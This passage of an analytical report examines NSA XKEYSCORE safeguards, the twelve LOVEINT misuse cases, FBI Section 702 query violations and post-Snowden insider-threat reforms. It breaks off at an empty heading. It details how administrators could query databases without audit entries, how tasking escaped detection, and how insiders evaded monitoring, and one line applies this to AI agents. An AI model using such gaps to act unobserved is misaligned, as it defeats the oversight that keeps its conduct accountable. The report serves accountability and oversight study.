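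Live interception required tasking, which the NSA could also do with other tools. Greenwald describes a 2010 training guide in which analysts chose a legal reason and a targeting reason from pull-down menus, and the system then marked the person for surveillance. The guide shows how to fill in the request but doesn't settle whether a second person had to approve it before collection began, so it is weaker evidence for Snowden's claim than the search form is.

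An analyst in Snowden's position could probably look up almost anyone's address and read whatever the NSA held in the collections open to that account. That is a great deal of power, but less than the ability to tap anyone at will. Rogers's word "impossible" is harder to defend, unless he meant only live taps or what the law allowed.

The remaining safeguard was auditing. Analysts saw an on-screen warning that the system was audited, and supervisors periodically reviewed some searches. But "auditable" means only that somebody could check a search. Snowden told The Guardian that it was "very rare to be questioned", and that the usual advice to analysts who were questioned was to "bulk up the justification". In 2015 he added that most auditors were friends of the analysts, worked in the same office and had other duties. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the NSA has not published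 the share of searches that anyone reviewed. Even a perfect audit happens after the search, so it can deter misuse and lead to punishment, but an analyst who isn't deterred will already have read the results.

### The administrators' way in

The audit trail covered searches that analysts made through the web page. The Intercept studied a late-2012 manual for new XKEYSCORE administrators and found that administrators could query the underlying databases directly, apparently without leaving an entry in the analysts' log. Another weakness was that administrators appeared to share a single account when they configured the servers.

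When administrators share an account, investigators may be able to see that somebody changed a setting but not who did it. John Adams, a former head of security at Twitter, told The Intercept that the shared account meant administrators' changes "cannot be logged". That seems overstated, because the system could still have recorded the changes themselves. The NSA may also have monitored its administrators in ways the manual doesn't cover. Judging by the manual, though, the agency's best safeguard applied to analysts but not to administrators.

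This limits the value of the official assurances. The NSA said it could audit every search "by an NSA analyst", which may well have been true, and Rogers and Ruppersberger said much the same. Neither statement covered an administrator who went directly to the database. Snowden was working as an administrator when he started copying documents, though from other servers. It is not publicly known how many XKEYSCORE sites one administrator could enter. Each site had its own database, so direct access at one might have exposed only that site's traffic, whereas an analyst's query ran across all sites.

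An administrator could also do more than search. The sorting rules determine which tags a session receives, so someone who could change them without approval might hide a whole category of traffic from searches that relied on the tags, even though the raw data stayed unchanged in the database. Analysts could write rules too, and by 2009 the more complex ones could reach field sites around the world within hours, but analysts needed approval for new rules. If Schneier was right that this was because a rule might slow the servers, the NSA took more care over new rules than over searches that might expose a stranger's private life.

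### The oversight board's study

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member federal agency that reviews security programmes, is the only independent body known to have studied XKEYSCORE at length. It decided in 2014 to examine several activities under Executive Order 12333, and NSA staff briefed it on the tool between May 2015 and November 2016. The board then lost too many members to act. It resumed the work in 2019 and finished a classified study of about 56 pages in December 2020. Its general report on the executive order, published in 2021, contained three paragraphs on XKEYSCORE, as The Markup pointed out.

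Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic appointee to the board, thought the study was a failure. In a statement that the government declassified in June 2021, he wrote that it read "more like a book report" than an independent analysis. He complained that the board had not properly assessed the oversight mechanisms or examined how the NSA collected the traffic, and that it had ignored the use of artificial intelligence with the system. This last omission matters for estimating reach, because the main practical limit on an analyst was the time it takes to read the results, and software can read far faster.

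The board also did not weigh the tool's benefits against its drawbacks. It did not work out how many people the surveillance affected or how many attacks it had stopped, according to FedScoop. The NSA is therefore still the only source for its best-known figure, that XKEYSCORE had helped to capture over 300 terrorists by 2008.

LeBlanc was also troubled by the legal paperwork. The board asked in 2015 for the NSA's legal analysis of XKEYSCORE and received a 13-page memo dated 2016, which suggested that nobody had written one until the board asked. The NSA later told the board that earlier analyses existed, but LeBlanc said it had not handed them over. A spokesperson said the agency's general counsel had carried out "appropriate legal reviews". LeBlanc also found the memo out of date. In passages quoted in emptywheel's *The Republican PCLOB Cover-Up of NSA’s XKEYSCORE Use*, he noted that it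 relied on decades-old Supreme Court precedent and left out recent rulings on electronic surveillance.

LeBlanc's most serious charge was that the board approved its report without asking for specific information about XKEYSCORE compliance incidents. The board had learned in November 2020 of incidents from the previous year, some of which the NSA had classed as "questionable intelligence activities", meaning there was reason to believe they broke the law, an executive order or certain policies. The numbers are blacked out in his statement, but officials told The Washington Post that there had been hundreds of incidents in 2019 and that most of them fell into this category.

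An unnamed official told The New York Times that the incidents were relatively minor, such as when an analyst might have mistyped a name and pulled up information about the wrong person. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the official category is broad enough to include honest mistakes. A typing error like this would bring up a stranger's information because XKEYSCORE runs the search as entered, and it would presumably do the same for an analyst who typed that name on purpose. Because the board did not request the details, outsiders can't tell how many of the hundreds of incidents were deliberate.

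Adam Klein, the Republican who chaired the board until June 2021, defended the study as "highly factual, substantive and apolitical". He said the board had asked hard questions about where and how the NSA collected the data, and about compliance and oversight. LeBlanc answered that the report included only "minimal" information about collection, and that nobody had analysed it. They may both be right, since the board could have asked these questions but put little about them in the report.

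LeBlanc also objected that the NSA had no lesson on the privacy rules specific to XKEYSCORE. An official replied that analysts learned those rules before getting access to any system, and that the agency was adding such a lesson on the board's recommendation. This qualifies the NSA's 2013 assurance that the required training covered both the tool and the analyst's legal duties. LeBlanc and his colleague Ed Felten also proposed tagging communications that seemed to belong to Americans, so that the software could help later searches avoid them instead of relying only on analysts to remember the rule. The board did not adopt the proposal.

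The vote was disputed as well. The board approved the study by voice vote, with no recorded opposition. LeBlanc said he had abstained, shocked that the board was voting at all, and the next day he asked the board's lawyer to record his vote as a no. He believed the majority had hurried because one member's term was about to end. emptywheel suggested that Klein may have been shielding the NSA, but the evidence is mainly the timing. By then the study had taken six years, and its scope had been set during a period of Democratic control.

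### What is known since 2020

The board released the study itself in February 2024, with heavy redactions. Savage, who had covered LeBlanc's dissent for the Times, found nothing newsworthy in it that had not already come out in 2021 (*PCLOB Releases Its (Very Redacted) XKEYSCORE Study*). Readers therefore still can't judge whether LeBlanc or Klein described the study fairly.

It is also unclear how far the NSA followed the board's advice. In its *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022), the board gave the status of each of its earlier recommendations on other programmes, but left out those on XKEYSCORE because the assessment was classified. It promised Congress a secret annex and said it would then work with the agencies on a public version. The board's list of *Oversight Reports* includes no later assessment of the tool.

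Findings about other NSA systems give some hints. On the NSA's former programme for collecting Americans' call records, the oversight board reported that automated checks by then cut off analysts whose training had lapsed, so the agency's software can enforce at least one condition of access. But a watchdog report from September 2021 found that the NSA still lacked a system meant to stop improper searches for Americans in data collected under Section 702, the part of FISA that covers foreigners abroad. POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, later obtained the report, which did not deal with XKEYSCORE itself.

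The published figures for XKEYSCORE's sites, servers and storage times are more than fifteen years old. More websites and apps encrypt their traffic than in 2009, which should leave analysts with less content to read, but storage is also cheaper and software is better at sifting data. No public document shows the net effect of these changes, or whether administrators still share an account. The redacted study is due to be declassified on 31 December 2046, according to a library catalogue entry.

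## What do the LOVEINT cases show about misuse and detection?

Outsiders can't tell how many of the 2019 XKEYSCORE incidents were deliberate, but the NSA has described some older cases that were. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) listed 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse since the start of 2003. Inspector General George Ellard signed the letter on 11 September 2013, three months after the first Snowden stories.

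The nickname LOVEINT fits eight of the twelve cases, in which someone spied on a spouse or a current or former partner. In two more, Ellard did not explain how the employee knew the people concerned. In the last two, one analyst looked into a target's relative and another searched a country's phone numbers to practise its language.

### The twelve cases

The numbering below is Ellard's. The delay runs from the first known misuse to its discovery.

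| Case | What the employee did | How it came to light | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query: girlfriend's phone number, 2004 | Own disclosure before a polygraph | About 7 years | Justice Department declined to prosecute; retired before discipline |
| 2 | Tasking: girlfriend's number, for about a month in 2003 | Polygraph and interview before retirement | About 2 years | Retired before the investigation ended |
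| 3 | Tasking: a foreign number from her husband's phone, 2004 | Own disclosure to NSA Security | Within the year | Resigned before dismissal |
| 4 | Tasking: nine women's numbers, about 1998 to 2003 | A partner's suspicion | About 5 years | Unpaid suspension, then resigned |
| 5 | Tasking: three foreign women, 2001 to 2003 | The employee's agency, by means not stated | Not stated | Resigned before discipline |
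| 6 | Unclear: gained access to collection on two foreigners | Polygraph | Not stated | Reprimand, 10-day unpaid suspension, loss of a new posting |
| 7 | Tasking: numbers of her boyfriend and other foreigners, 2011 | Own disclosure during another investigation | Within the year | Resigned before discipline |
| 8 | Query: six e-mail addresses of an American former girlfriend | Audit | 4 days | Demotion, extra duty, half pay for two months |
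| 9 | Query: numbers of his girlfriend and a language teacher, and his own name, 2005 to 2006 | Compliance office, by means not stated | Under 2 years | Resigned before dismissal |
| 10 | Query: a target's relative in the United States, 2008 | Audit | Within the year | Written reprimand |
| 11 | Query: wife's communications, 2009 | Audit | Within the year | Demotion, extra duty, half pay for two months, loss of access to secrets |
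| 12 | Query: a country's phone numbers, 2009 | Audit | Within the year | Suspension of access to secrets |

Audits uncovered four cases. Five came to light through the employee's own disclosure or a polygraph, one through a partner's suspicion, and two through an agency or compliance office, though Ellard did not describe how it found out. Press counts differ, and the Center for Public Integrity credited audits and other internal checks with only two cases, although four of Ellard's entries mention an audit.

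### From four days to seven years

The quickest discovery came in case 8, which reached the inspector general in 2005. On his first day with access to the system, a service member at a site in the United States queried six e-mail addresses belonging to an American former girlfriend. A review of the site's audit records found the searches four days later. He testified that he had wanted to practise on the system, that the queries had returned nothing and that he had not read any American's e-mail.

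The employee in case 1 went undiscovered for seven years. In 2004, while working abroad, he queried his own home phone number and that of his girlfriend, a foreigner, "out of curiosity." The system blocked the first search because the number belonged to an American. It ran the second, and he looked at the metadata on her phone. He admitted this in 2011, when he was due to take a polygraph. The filter checked nationality but not the purpose of the search, so it did not protect his girlfriend.

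In case 3, a woman working at a foreign site found an unfamiliar foreign number on her husband's mobile phone and suspected an affair. She tasked the number, and the system collected her husband's calls. When she returned from the posting later in 2004, she reported herself to NSA Security. She resigned before the agency could dismiss her.

The longest-running misuse was case 4. From about 1998 to 2003, an employee working abroad tasked the phone numbers of nine foreign women and listened to their conversations. He also traced the contacts of one number, a technique known as call chaining, and tasked the numbers he found. He twice collected an American's communications. The misuse ended after one of the women, who was in a sexual relationship with him, told a government colleague she suspected he was listening to her calls, and the colleague reported it. She could raise the alarm partly because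 she worked for the United States government, since a woman outside it might not have known whom to tell.

### Starting new collection alone

At least four of these employees ordered new collection for private reasons (cases 2, 3, 4 and 7), and the man in case 5 "targeted" three women, which probably means he did too. Ellard did not mention anyone else's approval in any of these cases. If the rules required a second person to approve the order, that person either didn't check the reason or accepted a false one. In practice, one employee's decision was enough to make the system start recording a stranger's calls, and in case 4 this happened at least nine times.

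These cases make it more plausible that Snowden could order new collection without prior approval, as he told *The Washington Post*. They don't support his claim about a federal judge, because the numbers these employees tasked were foreign, and in case 1 the system blocked even a simple query on an American's number.

All five tasking cases happened at foreign sites, as did nine of the twelve cases overall. The pattern may just reflect where most of the known offenders worked, or staff at foreign sites may have had broader permissions or less supervision than staff at headquarters.

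### What the audits caught

All four cases that auditors found were queries. Leaving out case 6, which is unclear, the list has six queries and five tasking cases. If audits had been equally likely to find any of these eleven, the chance that all four would be queries is 15 in 330, or about one in 22. So the pattern is probably not a coincidence, although the agency in case 5 may have used an audit that Ellard didn't mention.

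One possible explanation is that auditors concentrated on queries. Another is that auditing improved, since four of the five tasking cases began before 2005 and the audit discoveries date from 2005 to 2009. Case 7 counts against that. In 2011 an employee tasked the numbers of her boyfriend and other foreigners she had met socially, and the inspector general learned of it only because she mentioned it during an unrelated investigation.

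Tasking is the more intrusive act, yet in the four clearest tasking cases the agency relied on an employee's admission or a victim's suspicion to detect the misuse. These methods are also the hardest to apply to an AI agent, which can't be given a polygraph test.

Auditors did catch one case that looked almost like normal work, much more so than six queries about a former girlfriend. In case 10, an analyst reading the messages of a legitimate target learned that the target had a relative in the United States, and then searched for information about the relative. Someone evidently examined the reason for the searches as well as the search terms, a check that XKEYSCORE's logs could not provide by themselves.

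Several of the employees gave partly official reasons. The woman in case 7 said she entered the numbers of people she met to make sure they weren't "shady characters", and the man in case 9 said he was checking for security problems. The man in case 2 wanted to know whether his girlfriend was involved with local officials in a way that might get him into trouble. An auditor with no other evidence might accept reasons like these.

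### Why twelve is a minimum

The 12 cases include only misuse that somebody discovered and the inspector general substantiated. Ellard's office had two more investigations open and was reviewing another allegation. The list also covers only intentional misuse of the NSA director's signals intelligence powers, so it leaves out mistakes and misuse of other agencies' powers.

The larger gap is the cases that nobody discovered. If the agency detects a share *d* of all cases, the 12 known cases imply a total of 12/*d*. That is 24 cases if it detects half of them and 120 if it detects one in ten.

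Using a single value of *d* is a simplification, because tasking seems to have been harder to detect than querying. If, for illustration, half of the improper query cases were detected but only a tenth of the improper tasking cases, the six known query cases would imply a total of 12, and the five known tasking cases a total of 50.

Nobody has published a reliable value for *d*. One way to estimate it would be to run two independent checks on the same staff and count how many offenders both caught. Ellard's list can't be used for this because it gives only the check that found each case first.

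The delays also make the later years look better than they were. If some employees confess only after seven years, a list compiled in 2013 will miss some of the misuse from 2007 onwards. Similarly, Congress's audit office, the GAO (2026), reported that the FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules for assessments, a kind of preliminary inquiry, and that the FBI thinks this probably undercounts the breaches.

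### The agency's answer and its critics

The NSA says that deliberate misuse is rare and that its safeguards work. In December 2014 it referred to "the very few cases" of intentional misuse and said that it investigated each one thoroughly, reported it to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board and the Justice Department as required, and took appropriate action. The list gives some support to this position, since twelve cases in more than ten years is few for an agency with such broad access, and auditors found one of them within days. Periodic polygraphs gave the agency another chance to learn about misuse that its auditors had missed.

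Techdirt's *DOJ Still Won't Admit If It Took Any Action Against NSA Analysts* draws the opposite conclusion, that many other cases never come to light, because many of the employees reported themselves, some of them years later. The Center for Public Integrity thought the low total could mean either that the staff were very disciplined or that the auditing was poor. The total cannot show which, because 12 cases could result from rare misuse with good detection or common misuse with poor detection. But the long delays in cases 1, 2 and 4 are direct evidence of poor detection, at least in those years.

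A third criticism is that the list is incomplete. emptywheel's *Half the LOVEINT Violations Committed by Non-NSA Employees* (2013) reports that the NSA's internal records class about 9 per cent of its violations as failures of "due diligence", meaning that the analyst knew the rule and broke it anyway. emptywheel calls these violations wilful, which may be too strong, because an analyst who skips a required check in a hurry is not spying on anyone for private reasons. Still, knowing violations were evidently more common than Ellard's list suggests. emptywheel also noticed that about half of the twelve offenders seemed to belong to other agencies, so the NSA depended on those agencies to supervise some of the people using its systems.

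The civilian offenders received light penalties. Seven of the nine resigned or retired before anyone imposed a final penalty, while all three military offenders lost rank, pay or access. Ellard's office recorded six referrals to the Justice Department and no prosecutions. In October 2013, Grassley asked Attorney General Eric Holder what the department had done about the cases. Holder promised in January 2014 to answer soon, but Grassley still had no answer more than a year later.

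### The FBI's improper searches

The FBI's searches of data collected under Section 702 provide a much larger record of misuse, most of it careless. The data includes messages from Americans who wrote to foreign targets, and the FBI receives the communications of about 3 per cent of those targets. FBI staff may generally search these communications only for foreign intelligence, on the basis of specific facts, and with terms narrow enough to avoid returning unrelated material.

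*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, traces the history of the violations. From about 2016, the department's reviewers found more and more searches that broke the rule, often because staff had misunderstood it. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, found that the FBI's procedures, as staff applied them, were inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In 2020 and 2021, FBI staff improperly searched for information about members of Congress, people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

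The design of the software made such mistakes more likely and more harmful. Until 2021, searches included the Section 702 data by default, so some staff searched it without realising. A "batch job" let a user run many search terms with a single justification, so one bad decision could affect thousands of people. By comparison, most of Ellard's cases involved a handful of people each.

A search with an official purpose shows the scale one user can reach. In the first half of 2021, the FBI ran about 3.2 million queries about Americans. Almost all came from a few large batches that one user ran to look for potential victims of a Russian cyber threat, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board's staff wrote the report, and the board has not voted on it.

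The totals have since fallen steeply. The staff report counts 119,383 search terms relating to Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The Justice Department now reviews every search that the FBI identifies as concerning an American. For April 2024 to April 2025, it found that 98.66 per cent followed all the rules and 99.3 per cent met the basic test for a permitted search. At those rates, the 7,413 search terms of 2025 would include about 100 that broke the rules, roughly half of them by failing the basic test.

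Part of the fall may be in legitimate searches. Justice Department officials suggested that some FBI staff now avoid them because they are tired of audits or worried about discipline for an honest mistake. If so, frequent auditing can also discourage searches that might have revealed a real threat.

### Careless or deliberate?

Most of the recent violations seem to be honest mistakes. The inspector general found that typing errors and other administrative slips accounted for most improper searches after April 2024. One analyst who misunderstood the rules also inflated the violation rate in the offices that reviewers sampled between December 2023 and May 2024. In those offices, 5.29 per cent of searches broke the rules, but the figure would have been 1.61 per cent without that analyst.

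Since 2023 the FBI has treated negligent searches differently from intentional or reckless misuse. An employee who makes a negligent search may have to repeat training or, after several violations, move to another job. The FBI refers intentional or reckless misuse to its Inspection Division and immediately removes the employee's access to the data. The oversight board's staff give a search for information about a "romantic interest" as an example of such misuse.

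From June 2023 to November 2024, the FBI reported no searches unrelated to its investigations, and so no LOVEINT cases. This is stronger evidence than the NSA's total of 12, because for part of the period reviewers checked every search the FBI had identified as concerning an American. But most of the known victims in Ellard's list were foreigners, and the FBI's reviewers check only samples of searches concerning foreigners. Staff had also mislabelled more than 60,000 searches in 2021, usually by failing to mark them as concerning Americans. A full review of the marked searches would have missed the unmarked ones.

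Reviewers can't check a search that the software hasn't recorded. In August 2024, Justice Department reviewers noticed that an FBI system let staff filter search results to one participant's messages. The department later decided that each use was a new search, which needed its own record and sometimes its own approval. The filter had been available since 2014, and nobody can count how often staff used it. The FBI switched it off in February 2025 and later restored it in a form that keeps records.

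The oversight board's staff consider the risk to privacy minimal because the filter almost always showed messages that the original search had already found. Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Congress that it remains unknown how many such searches there were and how often they broke the rules. Both points are reasonable. The filter may have revealed few new messages, but it could have turned a permitted search about a foreign group into an unapproved search for one American.

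The dispute now extends beyond the FBI. The American Prospect (2026), citing press reports, says the surveillance court renewed the programme on 17 March 2026 until March 2027 but objected to filtering tools at agencies with access to the raw data. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) concludes from similar reports that the FBI, NSA and CIA totals for 2025 are incomplete. The ruling is still secret. The government missed the 13 September legal deadline for declassifying it (Baratta, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, 2026), and the privacy group EPIC sued for its release on 24 November.

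## Did the reforms after 2013 narrow what one account can reach?

The checks on NSA and FBI searches apply mostly to analysts and investigators. After Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, the NSA also tried to tighten its control over administrators and anyone who could copy data out of its network. Its programme, "Secure the Net", eventually grew to 40 initiatives. In September 2013 the agency's chief technology officer, Lonny Anderson, told NPR that nobody could now do what Snowden had done. Defense Department auditors examined part of the programme in 2016. The cases of three other insiders, Harold Martin, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira, also give some idea of how much the agencies had learned from Snowden's case.

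### What each control limits

Some of the new controls make an account less powerful. Others make it harder to misuse the account unnoticed or to carry documents out of the building.

| Control | How it works | Effect on reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers of administrators | Administrators get only the powers their tasks require | Narrows what one account can alter |
| Data tagging | Labels on documents limit who can open them | Narrows what one account can read |
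| Fewer privileged users | The agency withdraws privileged access from people who don't need it | Leaves fewer accounts that can alter systems |
| Two-person control | A sensitive action or room requires two authorised people | Stops one person from using certain powers alone |
| Second authentication step | Administrators prove who they are in two separate ways | Makes it harder to use a colleague's account |
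| Limits on removable media | Only designated staff may copy data to portable devices | Leaves reach unchanged but makes removal harder |
| Monitoring of privileged users | Software records and checks what administrators do | Leaves reach unchanged but makes discovery likelier |

Of the reforms, only tiers and tagging reduce what one account can reach. Anderson said that tags would restrict each sensitive document to people who needed it and had authorisation from the NSA's leaders, and would let supervisors see what those people did with it. But the shared area that had held many of Snowden's documents stayed in use, so the protection depended on staff tagging the right documents. A draft like the STELLARWIND report would be safe only if somebody had tagged it before it was misplaced.

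The House Intelligence Committee thought that simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. None of them would have narrowed what his account could reach. Limits on removable media and two-person control over transfers make documents harder to remove, and detecting bulk copying helps an agency discover theft. With these measures in place, Snowden could still have read everything his account could open and remembered some of it, but he could hardly have left with a million files. An agency worried about mass theft may therefore find it easier to control how files leave than to work out what each employee needs to read.

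These controls do little about tasking. The LOVEINT cases suggest that one employee could order new collection for private reasons, and the controls in the table require a second person to approve such an order only if the agency chooses to apply two-person control to tasking. The government has kept most of the 40 initiatives secret, so the NSA may have dealt with tasking in one of those.

Congress pressed for some of the same changes. It directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its top tier of administrators and to some in the tier below, and told the Director of National Intelligence to try to reduce the top tier across all the agencies. But in July 2014, more than a year after the first Snowden story, many of the NSA's initiatives were still unfinished, including the second authentication step for administrators, which the committee considered relatively simple.

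### Seven initiatives at four sites

In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 initiatives. Congress asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to check whether the agency had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited. The auditors worked from January to July 2016 and chose seven initiatives on privileged access that they thought carried the most risk. They visited four sites: the NSA's headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not visit Hawaii, where Snowden had worked. They did not pick the sites or the initiatives at random, so the results can't be generalized to the whole agency.

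The NSA had fully carried out two of the seven initiatives. It had sorted its administrators into tiers by December 2014, and it had reviewed who held administrators' powers and withdrawn them from people who didn't need them.

The NSA had partly carried out two more measures. One was two-person control over data centres and machine rooms. The auditors found that staff followed consistent procedures for authorising entry, but at three of the four sites they saw unlocked server racks in the rooms, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. The other was the second authentication step, which the agency had not extended to all its high-risk administrators. Officials said they had no formal process for deciding which administrators in one of the tiers should get it first.

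The NSA fell short on the remaining three initiatives. It had not fully introduced technology to monitor what privileged users did, and it had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or the number of data transfer agents, who are authorised to move data on removable media. These failures matter more than the unlocked racks because they concern the kind of account Snowden had used and the means of getting documents out.

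### An agency that couldn't count its administrators

Before 2013 the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials said they had tracked them in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. The agency still gave the intelligence director's office a figure in June 2013, but it could not later support that figure with records.

Between July and September 2013 the NSA withdrew privileged access from one group of users and made them reapply by e-mail, with a justification. It did not require this of its other privileged users. The re-enrolment gave the agency a baseline count, and the number of users with that access then rose steadily until May 2016. The auditors thought the NSA should have started cutting from that baseline. Instead, the agency presented the baseline as a reduction from the earlier, unsupported figure.

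Suppose an agency guesses that it has 1,000 privileged users, and 800 remain after it makes people reapply. It can report a cut of 200, but if it actually started with 750, it has added 50. The NSA's figures remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it ended up with more privileged users than it had in Snowden's day.

Much the same happened with the data transfer agents. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the Snowden leaks. In January 2014 the agency required everyone who wanted the role to apply for it. It received fewer applications than its own unsupported estimate of the old total, and it declared the initiative complete that March. Over the next twelve months the number of approved agents rose. The NSA had set out to reduce that number, but its deputy chief information officer said the exercise was meant only to identify and vet the agents. Vetting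 them was a sensible aim, since a long list of vetted agents is safer than a corrupted list.

A rising number of privileged users doesn't prove that the danger rose. If the tiers worked, the NSA may have replaced a few very powerful accounts with a larger number of limited ones, which would be an improvement. Judging that would require the number of users in each tier over time.

The government made a redacted version of these findings public in June 2017, in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* credited the agency with implementing four of the seven steps, which slightly overstates its progress because two of those four were incomplete. The word "still" in the headline also went beyond the evidence, since the auditors had finished their work almost a year earlier.

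### The NSA's defence

The NSA called its progress "a good news story" and said it had greatly improved its security in a short time while continuing to do its job on a vast and complex network. It said no single plan could remove every threat, so it relied on layers of defence. Its chief information officer objected to the auditors' statement that the agency had cared more about taking action than about assessing risks, and asked them to replace it with wording such as "tactical" and "sense of urgency". He also said that finishing everything by the NSA director's deadline of June 2015 had not been feasible.

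The auditors accepted that the agency had acted under pressure and that nobody can eliminate insider threats, but they refused to change their wording because they thought the NSA should still have had a strategy and a way to measure whether each initiative worked. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, after it had started the initiatives. In some cases, officials wrote the internal report on an initiative after declaring it complete.

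Urgency explains the hasty re-enrolment in the summer of 2013 better than it explains the lack of a plan three years later. The chief information officer agreed with all the recommendations, but the auditors considered some of his answers incomplete. For example, his plan to extend the second authentication step did not include all system and network administrators. The House committee counted four of the initiatives as still outstanding in August 2016. The true number may have been higher, because the auditors found that the NSA had called some initiatives complete when they were not. In a 2017 statement to FCW's *Watchdog*, the agency said it had continued to improve its internal security but gave no figures.

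### Harold Martin: two decades of documents

Harold Martin's career as a government contractor ended in August 2016, the month the auditors reported. According to Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Contractor Gets 9 Years for Retaining Defense Data*, he had worked for at least seven companies since December 1993, on assignments at several agencies. He had at times held clearances up to Top Secret with access to sensitive compartmented information. In his home and car, investigators found classified material he had stolen over two decades, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. CyberScoop puts the collection at up to 50 terabytes.

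Martin was accused of taking material from the NSA, the CIA and other agencies. *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (Reuters, 2019) reported that officials never found proof that he had shared it with anyone. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information, and in July 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

Martin's reach came from many accounts combined. Tiers and tags limit what a person can open today, but they don't recover what the same person carried home from an earlier job. Control over what left the building failed most plainly, but vetting failed too, since each agency had required him to hold a clearance. His contracts overlapped with the NSA's reforms by three years. It isn't clear how much he took in that time, but for most of it the material sat undiscovered in his house. Politico reported in 2019 that the Russian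 security company Kaspersky tipped off the NSA after its researchers received strange messages from a Twitter account they connected with him.

Like Martin, NSA employee Nghia Pho took home "massive troves" of highly classified information, for which he was sentenced to 66 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*.

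### Joshua Schulte: permissions that he could restore

Joshua Schulte's case illustrates why accounts that can change permissions are especially dangerous. He was a developer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which builds hacking tools, and for a time he was also an administrator of one of the servers the developers used. In March 2016 the CIA moved him to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. Connected to India's *Ex-CIA employee sentenced to 40 years in prison*, which closely follows the Justice Department's version, reports that the next month he used administrator powers the CIA had left him with to give himself back control of a project from which he had been removed.

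That spring, according to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee stole at least 180 gigabytes of data from the developers' network, and possibly as much as 34 terabytes. Unlike the NSA, which could tell which documents Snowden had touched, the CIA could not tell what the thief had touched, because the network had no user monitoring and no thorough audit records. The agency learned of the theft a year later, in March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools and began to publish descriptions of them under the name "Vault 7". The task force admitted that if the thief had secretly given the data to a foreign government, the CIA might still not have known.

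The task force also found that users shared administrators' passwords, removable media had no effective controls, old data stayed available indefinitely, and most of the sensitive hacking tools were not in compartments. The NSA had set out to correct nearly the same weaknesses in 2013, and the task force acknowledged that the CIA had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches at other agencies. A separate inspector general's review, which the House committee cited, had found in August 2016 that the CIA did not yet require a second form of authentication on its main or mission systems, even from privileged users.

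Yet the network had passed the CIA's certification and met all the agency's requirements at the time. Those requirements were much looser for "mission systems" like this one, which individual units ran for their own operational work, than for the main office network. Training and security reviews for privileged users also focused on the main network, so they missed people like the developers, who had extraordinary access elsewhere.

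The final versions of the tools were in a better-protected folder on the network, and the task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have that folder. If so, this is evidence that dividing up a system can limit a theft even when its other defences are poor. The evidence is not strong, because the folder's size, several terabytes, also made it harder to copy, and the task force based its conclusion partly on WikiLeaks having published older versions of the tools when newer ones would have been easier to use. A thief or publisher may hold back a great deal, as journalists did when they published only a tiny fraction of Snowden's documents.

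In February 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the leak and for possessing child sexual abuse material, according to Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years for largest breach* (2024). The public knows of the task force's findings because a redacted excerpt became evidence in a court case. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained the excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

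### Jack Teixeira: colleagues who did not report him

Jack Teixeira was an airman first class, one of the lowest ranks in the Air Force. He worked as an IT specialist for the 102nd Intelligence Wing, an Air National Guard unit at Otis base on Cape Cod. He shared highly classified documents with a small group on the chat platform Discord, and they then spread much more widely (ABC News, 2023), which exposed the leak. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

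Teixeira was a junior IT specialist who helped keep a classified network running, which rarely requires reading the intelligence it carries. Ten years after Snowden, his clearance and network account still let him read material far outside his duties. The President's Review Group had described much the same problem in 2013.

The Air Force Inspector General blamed Teixeira for the leak but also found that people in his unit failed to act on what they knew. Some had information about as many as four suspicious incidents, and a few deliberately kept the full details from security officials. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. The wing's commander lost his post, and the Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

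The CIA had no system for noticing a theft from Schulte's network, whereas Teixeira's colleagues did notice his behaviour, but the warnings went no further. Monitoring software would have helped only if somebody had been willing to act on its alerts. Reform at a single agency also has limits when agencies share documents, because a secret is only as safe as it is at the least careful site that can open it. Nothing the NSA did at its headquarters could make supervisors on Cape Cod report a colleague.

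WikiLeaks revealed the CIA theft, the spread of documents online exposed Teixeira, and an outside company pointed to Martin. None of these insiders was discovered because an agency's software raised an alarm. But these cases are a biased sample, because the public hears mainly about failures. If monitoring stops an insider after ten documents, the agency has good reason to deal with the matter quietly. The cases are evidence that the controls were patchy, but they can't be used to estimate how often the controls worked.

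### What inspectors have found since 2024

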